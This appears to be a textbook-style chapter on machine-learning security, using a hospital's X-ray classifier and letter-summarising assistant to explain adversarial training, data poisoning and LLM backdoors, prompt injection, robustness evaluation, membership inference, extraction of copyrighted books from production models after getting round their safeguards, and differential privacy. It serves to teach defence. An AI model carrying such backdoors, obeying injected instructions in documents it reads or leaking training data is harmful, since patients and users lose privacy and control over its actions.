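The main defence against evasion is to attack the model during training. At each step, the training program alters the current batch of images so as to fool the model as it stands, and then updates the weights on those images with their correct labels. Mądry and colleagues write the aim as

min over *θ* of the average of [ max over *δ* of *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*) ]

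Here *θ* stands for the weights, *L* for the loss, *x* and *y* for an image and its correct label, and *δ* for a change of at most ε per pixel. The inner part finds the permitted change to each image that raises the loss most. The outer part searches for weights that keep the loss low despite that change. Training has to generate new altered images as the weights change. A hospital that adds one fixed batch of altered scans to its archive gets only part of the benefit, because an attacker can rerun the attack on the retrained model.

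In early work, Goodfellow and colleagues reduced the error rate on altered digits from 89.4% to 17.9% by including one-step changes in training. Training on random noise instead left the rate at 86% to 90%. But Mądry and colleagues found that when ε, the limit on the size of the change, is large, a network trained on one-step changes can learn to recognise those changes and have no resistance to iterated attacks.

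They therefore trained with iterated attacks. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the attacks could change each pixel by up to 8 levels out of 255. The network's accuracy was 87.3% on unaltered photographs, 56.1% after a one-step attack and 45.8% after a 20-step attack. Attack images made using an ordinarily trained copy of the network reduced accuracy only to 86.0%. The network also had to be large, because small ones trained in the same way assigned every image to the same class.

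Progress since then has been slow and has required a lot of computing power. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, varied the size of the model and the amount and quality of the training data, and reached 74% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images. Their trend lines level off near 90%. They estimate that even with unlimited data, matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ calculations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fast processors then available. A small test with people suggested that humans also reach only about 90%, because roughly a tenth of the altered images no longer match their labels. Flawed test images therefore account for part of the gap between 74% and 100%, but most of it reflected real weaknesses in the models of the time.

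Adversarial training also makes a model less accurate on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models, published up to 2024, with ordinary models. The most robust CIFAR-10 model scored 75.28% under a standard set of attacks and 93.6% on unaltered images. The best ordinary model scored 99.5% on unaltered images, but it also had a different design, so this comparison exaggerates the accuracy lost to adversarial training. For ImageNet, a dataset of larger photographs, Bunzel compared each model with an ordinary one of the same or a very similar design and found an average loss of 8.5 percentage points.

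The defence may not be worthwhile for the hospital, because it would cause extra mistakes on real patients every day and help only if somebody attacked. The hospital knows its clinics, so it could instead accept only images sent directly from a scanner and have a radiologist check surprising results. It would still be exposed to a compromised scanner or a tired radiologist. The operator of a malware detector faces deliberate evasion all the time and can't choose who sends it files, so it has more reason to accept the loss of accuracy.

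Adversarial training covers only the kind and size of change used in training. The accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' digit classifier fell sharply once the changes slightly exceeded the ε used in training. The guarantee does not extend to an attacker who rotates a scan or covers one corner of it. Testing a defence against attackers who adapt to it is a separate, difficult problem.

### Poisoning and backdoors

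Bad labels scattered through the training data can make a model worse at everything, but the hospital would probably notice that during testing. A backdoor is harder to notice because ordinary test images don't contain the trigger.

BadNets, a 2017 study by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, made this danger widely known. Their street-sign classifier did well on ordinary signs but mistook a stop sign with a small sticker on it for a speed limit sign. They focused mainly on customers who pay someone else to train a model or who download one. As with the marked scans in the hospital's archive, the attacker only needs to add mislabelled examples. Because the trigger predicts their label perfectly, training lowers the loss by linking the two.

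Earlier experiments on poisoning language models assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. Under that assumption, larger datasets are harder to poison. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), the attacker would need to control 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) asked whether a fixed number of documents might be enough.

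The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. Larger models got proportionally more text, as is usual, and for the two smaller sizes the researchers also tried half and double the usual amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random into each training set and ran every combination three times. Each poisoned document began with an extract from an ordinary text, followed by the trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The poisoned documents were meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger phrase but otherwise write normally.

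To test for the backdoor, they gave each model 300 text openings, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of what it wrote. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is, and gibberish scores very high. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 on every size of model, raising perplexity by over 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and only 0.00016% of the largest model's.

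Further experiments suggest that the result isn't limited to gibberish. Souly and colleagues took a partly trained public model with 6.9 billion weights and trained it to switch from English to German after the trigger. Again, success depended mostly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on, and much less on their share of the data. They then fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests except when the trigger was present. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack, and the model still behaved normally on near-copies of the trigger. Souly and colleagues suggest that the attack needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data, regardless of what other data comes in between. This would fit their finding that packing many poisoned examples into one update makes each example less effective.

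The study shows that diluting the poison with more clean text isn't a dependable defence, but not that 250 web pages can put a dangerous backdoor into a commercial assistant. The largest model tested had 13 billion weights, and nobody knows whether the number of poisoned pages needed stays the same in much larger ones. The behaviours were simple, and more complicated ones may need more examples. Above all, the researchers didn't test whether backdoors planted at the start survive the later training that turns a raw model into a helpful and harmless assistant. They call the earlier evidence on this inconclusive. Their own German backdoor slowly weakened during further clean training, and the speed depended on how they had planted it, in ways they couldn't explain.

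The hospital could filter the data before training by tracing where each scan came from, having a second doctor check the labels, and searching for marks that occur with only one diagnosis. Souly and colleagues point out that the defender has an advantage because she can inspect the data after the attacker has chosen his examples. But 250 documents are easy to miss among hundreds of millions, and some need not look suspicious. Souly and colleagues cite research in which a model learned a planted response that never appeared in its training data, so searching for the response would have found nothing.

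The hospital can also test the finished model for backdoors or train it further on data it trusts. Testing works best when the testers have a good idea of what the trigger looks like, and further training may weaken a backdoor without removing it. It is probably most useful to restrict who can change the training data and to keep earlier versions so that staff can see what changed. If the data was collected from the public web, the hospital can only keep earlier versions.

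### Prompt injection

The hospital now adds a language-model assistant that summarises referral letters. A stranger could write a letter that tells the assistant to do something else, and the assistant may follow that instruction. The stranger doesn't need to alter the weights or the training data, and can write the instruction in plain English.

This happens because a language model receives instructions and data as a single sequence of tokens and continues it. The sequence contains the developer's instructions, the doctor's request and the text of the letter. Labels can mark where each part begins, and suppliers train their models to give priority to the developer. But this priority is a learned tendency, like a classifier's tendency to label a certain kind of scan "healthy", and an attacker can look for inputs on which it fails.

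Databases once had a similar problem, as Vassilev and colleagues' comparison suggests. Programmers pasted a visitor's text into a command, so a visitor who knew the command language could add more commands. The usual remedy is to send the command and the text separately, so that the database treats the text only as data. A language model can't separate the two as cleanly, because it follows requests and understands letters through the same calculation over the same tokens. Telling the assistant to ignore any instructions in letters helps, but it doesn't create that separation, because the warning is also text.

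How much damage follows depends on what the application allows the model to read and do:

| What the assistant can do | What an injected instruction could cause | A possible control | What the control leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise one letter | A false or incomplete summary | The doctor checks the original letter | She may be too busy to check |
| Search patient records | Another patient's details in the summary | The search covers only the patient in the letter | Misuse of that patient's own record |
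| Search records and send email | Records leave the hospital | The software allows only approved addresses | Harmful messages to approved addresses |
| Change appointments | Missed or delayed treatment | A member of staff approves each change | Staff may approve without reading |

The same sentence in the same letter causes a nuisance in the first row and a serious breach in the third, although the model is identical. A record of the problem that names only the model would therefore leave out the tools and data that the hospital's developers connected, which matter most to the hospital.

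Limited permissions are the most reliable of these controls, because ordinary software can enforce them outside the model. If the email program only sends to addresses on a list, even a persuasive letter can't get the assistant to email anyone else. For a secret to leak, the assistant has to read text from an untrusted source, have access to the secret, and have some way to send it out. Removing any one of these prevents the leak, though some ways of sending information are less obvious than email, such as including it in a web address that the assistant opens.

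Permissions cannot stop the assistant from misusing powers it needs. If its job is to move appointments, an injected instruction may get it to move the wrong one. Requiring staff to approve actions helps when the actions are rare and important, but staff will stop reading the requests if there are hundreds of small ones a day.

Developers can also design the application to separate trusted from untrusted text. One model reads the letter but has no tools, and can return only a few fixed items, such as a date and a department from a list. A second component can act on these items but never receives the letter. An injected sentence can still produce a wrong date, but it can't send an email. This design works only for tasks whose possible answers the developer can list in advance, so it doesn't suit the many people who want an assistant for letters that don't fit a form.

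Some suppliers add a detector that checks text for injected instructions before the main model reads it. This helps against crude attacks. But the detector is usually a learned classifier, so it is vulnerable to evasion too, and an attacker who can try many versions of the text may find one that it lets through.

An assistant that reads screenshots or scanned letters can pick up instructions written in them, and filters that check only typed text will miss these instructions. The transferred images that make commercial models describe the wrong picture could also mislead an assistant without giving it any instruction. For example, an assistant could mistake an altered scan for a healthy one and cancel the follow-up appointment. Separating trusted text from untrusted text would not prevent this, because the assistant would be correctly following the developer's instructions based on a false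 description.

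## What must a robustness claim state before others can rely on it?

A supplier that calls its model "robust" tells a hospital very little. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of image classifiers built to resist evasion, lists a network that labels 79.28% of unaltered photographs correctly. Its accuracy falls to 18.50% under a standard set of attacks and to 7.40% under a more persistent attack. The network and the limit on how much each pixel can change are the same in both tests, so a supplier could truthfully quote any of the three figures.

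The figures 18.50% and 7.40% are robust accuracies, meaning the share of all test images that a model still labels correctly after an attacker has tried to alter them. Robust accuracy depends on the attacker's skill as well as on the model, so a better attack can lower it. Several well-known defences had high robust accuracies until someone other than their developers attacked them.

### Obfuscated gradients

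Many attacks follow the model's gradient, so a defence can look strong only because it makes the gradient useless. Suppose the hospital rounds every pixel to one of ten grey levels before the scan reaches the classifier. A tiny change to a pixel usually doesn't change its rounded value, so the gradient is zero and the attack program has no direction to follow. But the classifier itself is as easy to fool as before, and an attacker who pushes enough pixels over a rounding threshold can still change the label.

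Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) showed in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* how common this effect was. They examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. The inventors of each defence claimed, without a formal proof, that it withstood attackers with full access. Seven of the defences relied on obfuscated gradients. The researchers broke six of these completely and one partially, within the limits the inventors had set for the attacker. In four cases the accuracy fell to 0%.

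The methods are fairly simple. If a defence uses an operation such as rounding, the attacker runs it normally, but when calculating the gradient she omits it or replaces it with a smooth approximation. The result is slightly wrong but good enough over many small steps. If the defence changes each image at random, for instance by resizing it, she averages the gradient over many random draws. If the defence passes the image through a long loop of repeated calculations, in which the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows out of control, she rewrites the problem so that she doesn't have to calculate a gradient through the loop.

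Athalye and colleagues also list signs that an attack is failing because of a bad gradient:

- A one-step attack does better than an iterated one.
- An attacker without the weights does better than one who has them.
- The attack still fails on some images when it may change every pixel by any amount.
- Random changes fool the model where the gradient-based attack finds nothing.
- A much looser limit on the changes doesn't make the attack more successful.

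A properly working attack shouldn't produce any of these results. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of classifiers that read marks on voting papers, gives an example. An attacker who can change an image without limit can turn it into any other image, so the model's accuracy should fall to 0%. Under one such attack, a network still scored 16%. The researchers concluded that the attack had failed and worked on improving a different one.

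A test can also be bad without showing any of the signs. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object that researchers had begun to treat the list as sufficient, although it doesn't describe every case of obfuscated gradients, as Athalye and colleagues had themselves said. The same caution applies to *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026), which compares a gradient-based attack with one that estimates the gradient from the model's outputs. The estimating attack was weaker on every type of model except one. This is good evidence that the exception has a misleading gradient, but weaker evidence that the others don't, because the attack used only 16 or 32 samples for each estimate.

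### Adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defence by someone who knows how that defence works. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the inventors of new defences almost never ran such attacks in 2017, but a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues then re-examined 13 defences from leading conferences and circumvented all of them, although almost all had withstood adaptive attacks run by their inventors.

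The researchers used existing techniques to attack each defence. They read the paper and the code, guessed where the defence might fail, built an attack around that guess and revised it when it didn't work. The final attacks were simpler than those in the papers that proposed the defences. Many inventors had tested their defence with an attack that broke an earlier one, without adapting the attack to the new defence.

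Other evaluations used an attack program that maximized the wrong loss. In some tests, that loss could reach its highest possible value without the model making a mistake, so even a perfect search might have failed to find an error.

The network with three different accuracies was one of the 13. In each layer it keeps only the largest values and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image alters which values it keeps, so the output changes abruptly and the gradient is almost useless. The attack that produced the 7.40% figure partly avoided this problem by using random search instead of gradients. Tramèr and colleagues attacked another network with the same defence and reduced its accuracy to 0.16%, even though it had also had adversarial training.

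The team chose the 13 defences to illustrate different ideas, so the failure of all 13 doesn't show how often defences fail in general. The team also doesn't claim that the ideas are worthless. But the inventors of 12 defences accepted that the attacks worked, and the inventors of the thirteenth didn't reply. In 2025, researchers found that defences for language models also did far worse against adaptive attackers than in their original tests.

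Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each attack must be tailored to a particular defence. A supplier's score from a standard tool is therefore only part of the evidence. The hospital should also ask who tried to break this particular model, for how long, and which attempts failed.

### Certificates

A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that no change to a particular input within a stated limit will alter the model's label for it. For a long time, researchers could produce certificates only for small networks. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) improved a method that works with networks of any size because it treats the network as a black box.

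To use it, the hospital makes many copies of a scan and adds random noise to every pixel, drawn from a bell curve. It then runs the classifier on each copy and reports the most common label. The combination of classifier, noise and vote is called the smoothed classifier. If an attacker changes the scan slightly, she shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by a small distance, and only a limited share of the copies can change label. The vote for "pneumonia" therefore survives any change smaller than

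R = (σ/2)[Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)]

- R is the certified radius. It limits the total change to the scan, which the hospital calculates by squaring the change to each pixel, adding up the squares and taking the square root (the ℓ₂ distance).
- σ is the standard deviation of the noise, with pixel brightness running from 0 to 1.
- pA is the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, or a lower bound on it.
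- pB is the probability of the runner-up, or an upper bound on it.
- Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. Half of the curve's area lies below 0, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0, and 90% lies below 1.28, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28.

Suppose σ is 0.5, and 90% of noisy copies get the label "pneumonia" while 10% get "healthy". Then

R = 0.25 × [1.28 − (−1.28)] ≈ 0.64

At this distance the attacker has moved the cloud by 1.28 standard deviations. In the worst case, that reduces the share of "pneumonia" votes from 90% to exactly 50%, and any larger shift could change the result.

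Within a radius of 0.64, an attacker can change one pixel by about 163 of the 255 brightness steps, or 100 pixels by about 16 steps each, but much less per pixel if she spreads the change over the whole scan. The attack on a 784-pixel scan in the previous section changed every pixel by 0.05, for a total of 0.05 × √784 = 1.4, which is well outside the certified radius. On a scan of 224 by 224 pixels, even one brightness step per pixel comes to 0.88, which is also outside it. Cohen and colleagues note that larger images remain recognisable under more noise, so the hospital could raise σ to get a larger radius.

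The certificate applies to one scan and to the smoothed classifier, not to the original classifier. It does not cover a patch or a rotation that changes the pixels by more than R in total, or an intruder who replaces the weights file. It also does not guarantee that the label is right, since a misclassified scan can have a large radius too. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) notes that ordinary Gaussian noise certifies only this kind of total distance. Researchers have tried other kinds of noise for other limits, and some have proved negative results about the whole approach.

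The hospital also has to estimate pA from samples. If it saw "pneumonia" on 90 of 100 copies and wanted 99.9% confidence, the highest lower bound it could claim for pA would be less than 0.8, and R would drop below 0.4. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies of each image, which took 110 seconds per ImageNet photograph. A hospital can use far fewer copies if it only wants a label. But the method gives no answer when the vote is close, and an attacker can craft scans that often cause close votes.

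On ImageNet, their classifier had a certified accuracy of 49% at a radius of 0.5, meaning that it labelled 49% of the test photographs correctly with a certified radius of at least 0.5. It labelled 67% of unaltered photographs correctly. At a radius of 3.0, the best certified accuracy was 12%, and the classifier that achieved it labelled 44% of unaltered photographs correctly.

Certified accuracy is a lower bound on a model's accuracy under any permitted change to its inputs, and accuracy under known attacks is an upper bound. The developers of one small network on RobustBench proved that it classifies at least 32.24% of images correctly under any permitted change, and the strongest known attacks reduce its accuracy to 32.64%. Its robustness is therefore known almost exactly, but it labels only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly.

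### RobustBench in 2026

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, set up the leaderboard because researchers' own tests so often exaggerated how robust their models were. It runs the same set of four attacks, AutoAttack, on every model. If someone finds a stronger attack on a particular model, the leaderboard also shows the lower score. These are some of its results as of April 2026 for CIFAR-10, the set of small photographs, where attackers may change each pixel by 8 steps out of 255:

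| Model | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Lowest known robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson and colleagues' largest network | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| The same network with MeanSparse | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| Stable Neural ODE | 93.73% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training | 87.14% | 44.04% | 44.04% |
| Ordinary network without a defence | 94.78% | 0% | 0% |

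MeanSparse is an extra step that suppresses small variations in a network's internal values. It raised the network's score under AutoAttack, and Bunzel, who ranks models by that score, puts MeanSparse first. But when attackers used a smooth approximation of the step in their gradient calculation, the score fell below that of the network without it. The apparent gain was probably another result of a misleading gradient. Stable Neural ODE lost seven points to images that attackers had made using the model it was built from, so an attack made without access to the defended model worked better than one with full access.

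The scores are lower on harder datasets. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the RobustBench leader gets 75.22% of unaltered images right and 42.66% under attack. On ImageNet, where the attack may change each pixel by up to 4 steps, Bunzel's best model scores 78.80% on unaltered images and 62.12% under AutoAttack. *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (2026) reports a robust accuracy of 58.92% for the same model. The model also uses MeanSparse, so an attack adapted to that method's extra step may explain the difference.

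The leaderboard isn't a complete record of the field. Bunzel found no model on it from after 2024. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) claims an ImageNet result 11.4 points above the earlier record, but Bunzel's figures for the leaderboard include no such result.

RobustBench's maintainers agree that adaptive attacks are valuable but say that nobody can standardise them. They argue that standard attacks are accurate enough if the leaderboard restricts which models it accepts. The leaderboard's figures give this some support, since only four of the 98 defended CIFAR-10 models have a lowest known score more than a point below their AutoAttack score. However, the two scores also match when nobody has tried a stronger attack, so it's hard to say how many of the other 94 would keep their scores under one.

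### The fields of a test record

A robustness test record should let a stranger repeat the test and see where the result stops applying. It forms one part of the full vulnerability record. The hospital's might look like this:

| Field | Example | Reason for including it |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's goal | Get the label "healthy" for a scan that shows pneumonia | Causing any mistake is easier than causing a chosen one |
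| Attacker's access | Sends scans and reads labels; has no copy of the weights | The result may not hold if the weights leak |
| Limit on changes | 8 of 255 steps per pixel | A model trained for one limit may fail under another |
| Attack and compute budget | AutoAttack on a copy of the model; a query attack with 10,000 queries per scan; two weeks' work on an adaptive attack | Longer or better attacks may succeed |
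| Trials and uncertainty | No successes on 100 random scans; true rate could be about 3% | Small tests miss uncommon failures |
| Model version | Weights of 3 March, with the code that prepares scans | Retraining or new code can undo the result |
| Untested cases | Rotated scans, patches, a second scanner | Readers may otherwise assume that these are safe |
| Retest triggers | New weights, a new scanner, a change in access, a relevant new attack | Old results go out of date |

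The record also needs the accuracy on unaltered scans, because a classifier that always answers "pneumonia" would pass the hospital's test perfectly but be useless. Bunzel recommends adding the accuracy of a comparable undefended model, so that a buyer can see how much the defence reduces accuracy.

The choice of limit can greatly change the result. *Auto-ART* (2026), a paper on an automated testing tool, reports an average gap of 23.5 percentage points across ten models when it takes the worst result over several ways of measuring a change.

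Testing with more than one attack is advisable, even under a single limit on how the input may be changed. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) tests attacks that may alter only a few pixels, and states which images it used, how many pixels could change and how many steps each attack could take. Its new attack fooled models on 455 CIFAR-10 test cases where an older set of attacks failed, but the older set succeeded on 263 that the new attack missed.

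### Zero successes in 100 trials

If an attack's true success rate is *p*, each attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, and 100 independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰. For a rate of 3%, this is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 0.048. Roughly one test in 21 would therefore end without a single success, even though the attack works on 3% of scans. The usual 95% upper limit is the rate at which this probability is exactly 5%:

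(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

The limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of trials, so the hospital would need about 300 trials without a successful attack to bring it down to 1%. Even at a 3% success rate, an attacker who can try 23 different scans has a better than even chance of getting at least one through.

Uncertainty matters for other scores too. Auto-ART's tool for spotting misleading gradients found 11 of 12 known cases, so its 95% confidence interval runs from 64% to 100%. RobustBench's CIFAR-10 scores come from 10,000 test images, which gives a score of 73.71% a margin of error of about 0.9 points. The model with that score leads the MeanSparse version by 0.61 points, which is less than the margin of error, although comparing the two models image by image would measure the difference more precisely.

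The calculation for the hospital works only if the 100 scans are a random sample of those it receives. A hundred attempts on one scan would show little about the others. The calculation also covers only the attack that the tester ran. A different attack might succeed on every scan, and no number of trials with the first one would reveal this. The hospital therefore has to record its adaptive attempts, including the failed ones, separately from its statistics.

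A robustness result can become invalid even if the model's weights don't change. Suppose the hospital ran its query attack when clinics could see only labels, and later adds confidence scores to its replies. Attacks that use the scores are now possible, so the hospital has to run the test again with one of them.

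## What can outsiders extract from a model, and what can privacy engineering guarantee?

Confidence scores also help a clinic work out whose scans the hospital used for training, because models tend to be more confident about examples they were trained on. Outsiders can sometimes get a language model to repeat passages of its training text, or use a model's answers to build a copy of it.

| Attack | What the attacker sends | What signal she uses | What she learns |
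|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | A record she already has | Unusually high confidence in the correct answer | Whether the record was in the training data |
| Reconstruction of training data | Inputs that lead the model to produce training text or images | Output too close to a real record to be chance | All or part of a record she may never have had |
| Model extraction | Many varied inputs | The labels or scores that come back | The weights, or a copy that behaves similarly |

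Membership inference reveals the least about a record, since the attacker must already have it. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) lists two stronger attacks: attribute inference, which recovers only part of a record, and reconstruction.

### Membership inference

Membership can be sensitive in itself. If the hospital trained a model only on scans of patients with tuberculosis, anyone who could show that a patient's scan was in the training data would learn the patient's diagnosis.

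In the simplest attack, the attacker sends the scan to the model, calculates the loss from the model's confidence in the correct label, and guesses "member" if the loss is low. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) tested this on a classifier trained on half of CIFAR-10. When half of the candidates were members, the attack was right about 60% of the time. But among the 1% of images with the lowest losses, where its guesses should have been most reliable, only 48% were members. Some images are easy to classify, so their loss is low whether or not they were in the training data.

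Their Likelihood Ratio Attack, or LiRA, allows for this by estimating how models treat the same image with and without it in the training data. Against the hospital it would work like this:

1. The attacker gathers scans similar to the hospital's and trains many models of her own, called shadow models. Half of them have the target scan in their training data and half don't.
2. She takes each shadow model's confidence *p* in the correct label and converts it to log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), because the converted scores roughly follow a bell curve.
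3. She fits one curve to the scores of the models trained with the scan and another to the scores of the rest.
4. She sends the scan to the hospital and converts the confidence in the same way. She then divides the height of the first curve at that score by the height of the second. A large ratio suggests that the scan was in the training data.

Suppose the hospital's model assigns 99.3% confidence to the correct label, which converts to a score of about 5. The shadow models trained with the scan average 5 and those trained without it average 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The ratio is e^4.5, or about 90. For an easier scan, both groups might average 5, and the attacker could not use the same 99.3% to determine whether the scan was in the training data.

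With 256 shadow models, LiRA identified 8.4% of the CIFAR-10 members while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the non-members. The simple attack identified none at that false-positive rate. LiRA identified 27.6% of the CIFAR-100 members, but only 1.4% of the members of WikiText-103, a text dataset.

An attack's true-positive rate is the share of members it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of non-members it flags. Carlini and colleagues want researchers to compare attacks by their true-positive rates at very low false-positive rates, because average accuracy can hide serious leaks. In their example, an attack that identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random about everyone else has the same average accuracy as one that is right 50.05% of the time about anyone, even though the first exposes real people and the second is practically useless.

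False positives are also a problem because most candidates usually aren't members. Suppose an attacker has scans from 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 were in the training data. At the CIFAR-10 rates, she would flag 84 members and 99 non-members, so more than half of her flags would be wrong. If half of the candidates had been members, almost 99% of her flags would have been right.

In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier tests overrated the attack. Many assumed that half the candidates were members. They also attacked overconfident models and let the attacker set her threshold using the target's own training data, which a real outsider doesn't have. When Jebreel and colleagues trained models with standard techniques against overfitting, LiRA became much weaker. Starting from a pretrained model,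 as the hospital does, weakened it further and made the models more accurate. When they set thresholds from shadow models and limited members to at most 10% of candidates, the share of flagged records that were really members often fell well below the near-perfect levels of earlier tests.

The records flagged at the lowest false-positive rates also varied widely between training runs, so an auditor can't run the attack once and assume she has found the patients most at risk.

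This is reassuring for a typical patient, but less so for an unusual one. When Carlini and colleagues added mislabelled images and images from other sources to the training data, those were easier to identify than ordinary ones, so a patient with a rare condition is probably more exposed than most. A small gap between training and test accuracy is not a dependable sign of safety either, since some of their models had the same gap but differed a hundredfold in how many members the attack identified. Jebreel and colleagues suggest comparing the losses on training and test data instead. This comparison closely tracked LiRA's success in their experiments and doesn't require running an attack.

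LiRA takes a lot of compute to run on language models, because the attacker has to train so many of them. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained over 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion weights each. Their main measure was AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen member gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member, which is 0.5 for random guessing. Under typical training conditions the AUC never reached 0.7, and for the largest model it was 0.553. Repetition made the attack more successful, with the AUC rising from 0.620 to 0.744 when they trained a small model twice on half of the text instead of once on all of it.

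AUC is the kind of average that Carlini and colleagues warn about, so an attacker might still be able to identify a few texts with confidence despite these figures. The largest model was also much smaller than today's commercial ones, and the risk didn't rise or fall steadily with size.

### Memorised training data

A language model has memorised a passage if it can closely reproduce it. Earlier research, summarised in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025), found that memorisation increases with model size, the number of times a passage occurs in the training data, and the amount of context in the prompt. Some estimates suggest that between 0.1% and 10% of training sequences are memorised. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cautions that these are averages for particular models, datasets and methods. An extraction test can also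 miss memorised passages.

Suppliers train commercial models to refuse some requests and may filter their output, but these safeguards don't always prevent extraction. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four models in August and September 2025. In the most successful runs they recovered these shares of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, nearly word for word:

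- Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 95.8%
- Gemini 2.5 Pro: 76.8%
- Grok 3: 70.3%
- GPT-4.1: 4.0%

The researchers had to get round safeguards in the Claude and GPT models, but not in the other two. They tried eleven books still in copyright, and most experiments recovered 10% or less. The settings differed between models, so the figures can't be used to rank the suppliers, and newer models may behave differently. The researchers told the suppliers in September and waited 90 days before publishing. The method still worked on some systems at the end of the 90 days.

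A famous novel is close to a worst case, because copies and quotations of it appear across the web. A model is much less likely to reproduce a referral letter word for word if the letter occurs only once in the training data. But hospital archives contain duplicates too, for instance when staff copy a letter into several patient files.

A model can also produce text from its training data without having memorised it. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) points out that a capable model will repeat text already in the prompt, whether or not that text was in the training data. It therefore calls for a comparison with similar text from outside the training data. If the hospital's assistant completes the standard opening of a letter, the hospital should check how often it does the same for letters not used in training. If the rates are the same, the completions are not evidence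 of memorisation.

The hospital would need to test for extraction and membership inference separately, because Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between the success of the two attacks.

The X-ray classifier returns only labels and scores, so an attacker can't retrieve a scan from it directly. The attacker can instead search for an image that the model would label "pneumonia" with high confidence, a method called model inversion. Carlini and colleagues explain that this recovers general features of a group of examples, not an individual record.

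### Copying a model

A very simple model can be easy to extract. The classifier that added up 784 weighted pixels and a constant has 785 unknown numbers. If it returns its total, an attacker can learn the constant by sending a black image. An image with one white pixel then gives her the constant plus that pixel's weight, so 785 images reveal the whole model. At 50 images a day, this would take 16 days. Returning a confidence instead of the total may not help, because she can often convert it back with the formula from LiRA.

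A deep network has far more weights and does more than add up pixels, so recovering its weights exactly is much harder. Attackers usually train their own model on the target's outputs instead. Researchers used this method to build substitutes for models hosted by Amazon and Google. Even if a copy is less accurate than the original, it may be good enough to sell or to use in planning an evasion attack.

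Hiding confidence scores slows copying because a label carries less information than a score. Every useful answer still helps the copier a little, so a service with many users can't rule copying out, but it can make copying harder and watch for accounts that send many unusual images.

### Differential privacy

The privacy tests above show what known attacks can do. Differential privacy sets a limit that applies to every attack, including ones nobody has invented yet.

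Let *M* be a training procedure that involves some randomness, *D* a dataset, and *D*′ the same dataset with one record removed or blanked out. The procedure satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair of datasets and every set *S* of possible results,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ

The inequality must also hold with *D* and *D*′ swapped. Adding or removing one patient's scan can therefore raise the probability of any result to at most e^ε times its original value, plus a small allowance δ. A smaller ε makes the two datasets harder to tell apart.

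The "result" here can be all of the model's weights. The same limit then applies to anything an outsider infers from the weights or from any number of queries to the finished model.

To see what this means for membership inference, let *S* be the set of all models for which the attacker would say "member". If the scan was in the training data, the probability of getting such a model is her true-positive rate (TPR). If it wasn't, the probability is her false-positive rate (FPR). The definition therefore gives

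TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ

Under differential privacy with ε = 1, a negligible δ and a false-positive rate of 1%, an attacker can identify at most 2.718 × 1%, or about 2.7%, of the people in the training data. That is little better than the 1% she would identify by flagging people at random.

With ε = 8, the same calculation gives 2,981%, which sets no limit because the rate can't exceed 100% anyway. Swapping *D* and *D*′ gives a second limit of 99.97%, which is hardly more useful. The first formula restricts the attacker only at false-positive rates below about 0.03%. At a rate of 0.001%, she can identify at most 3% of the members.

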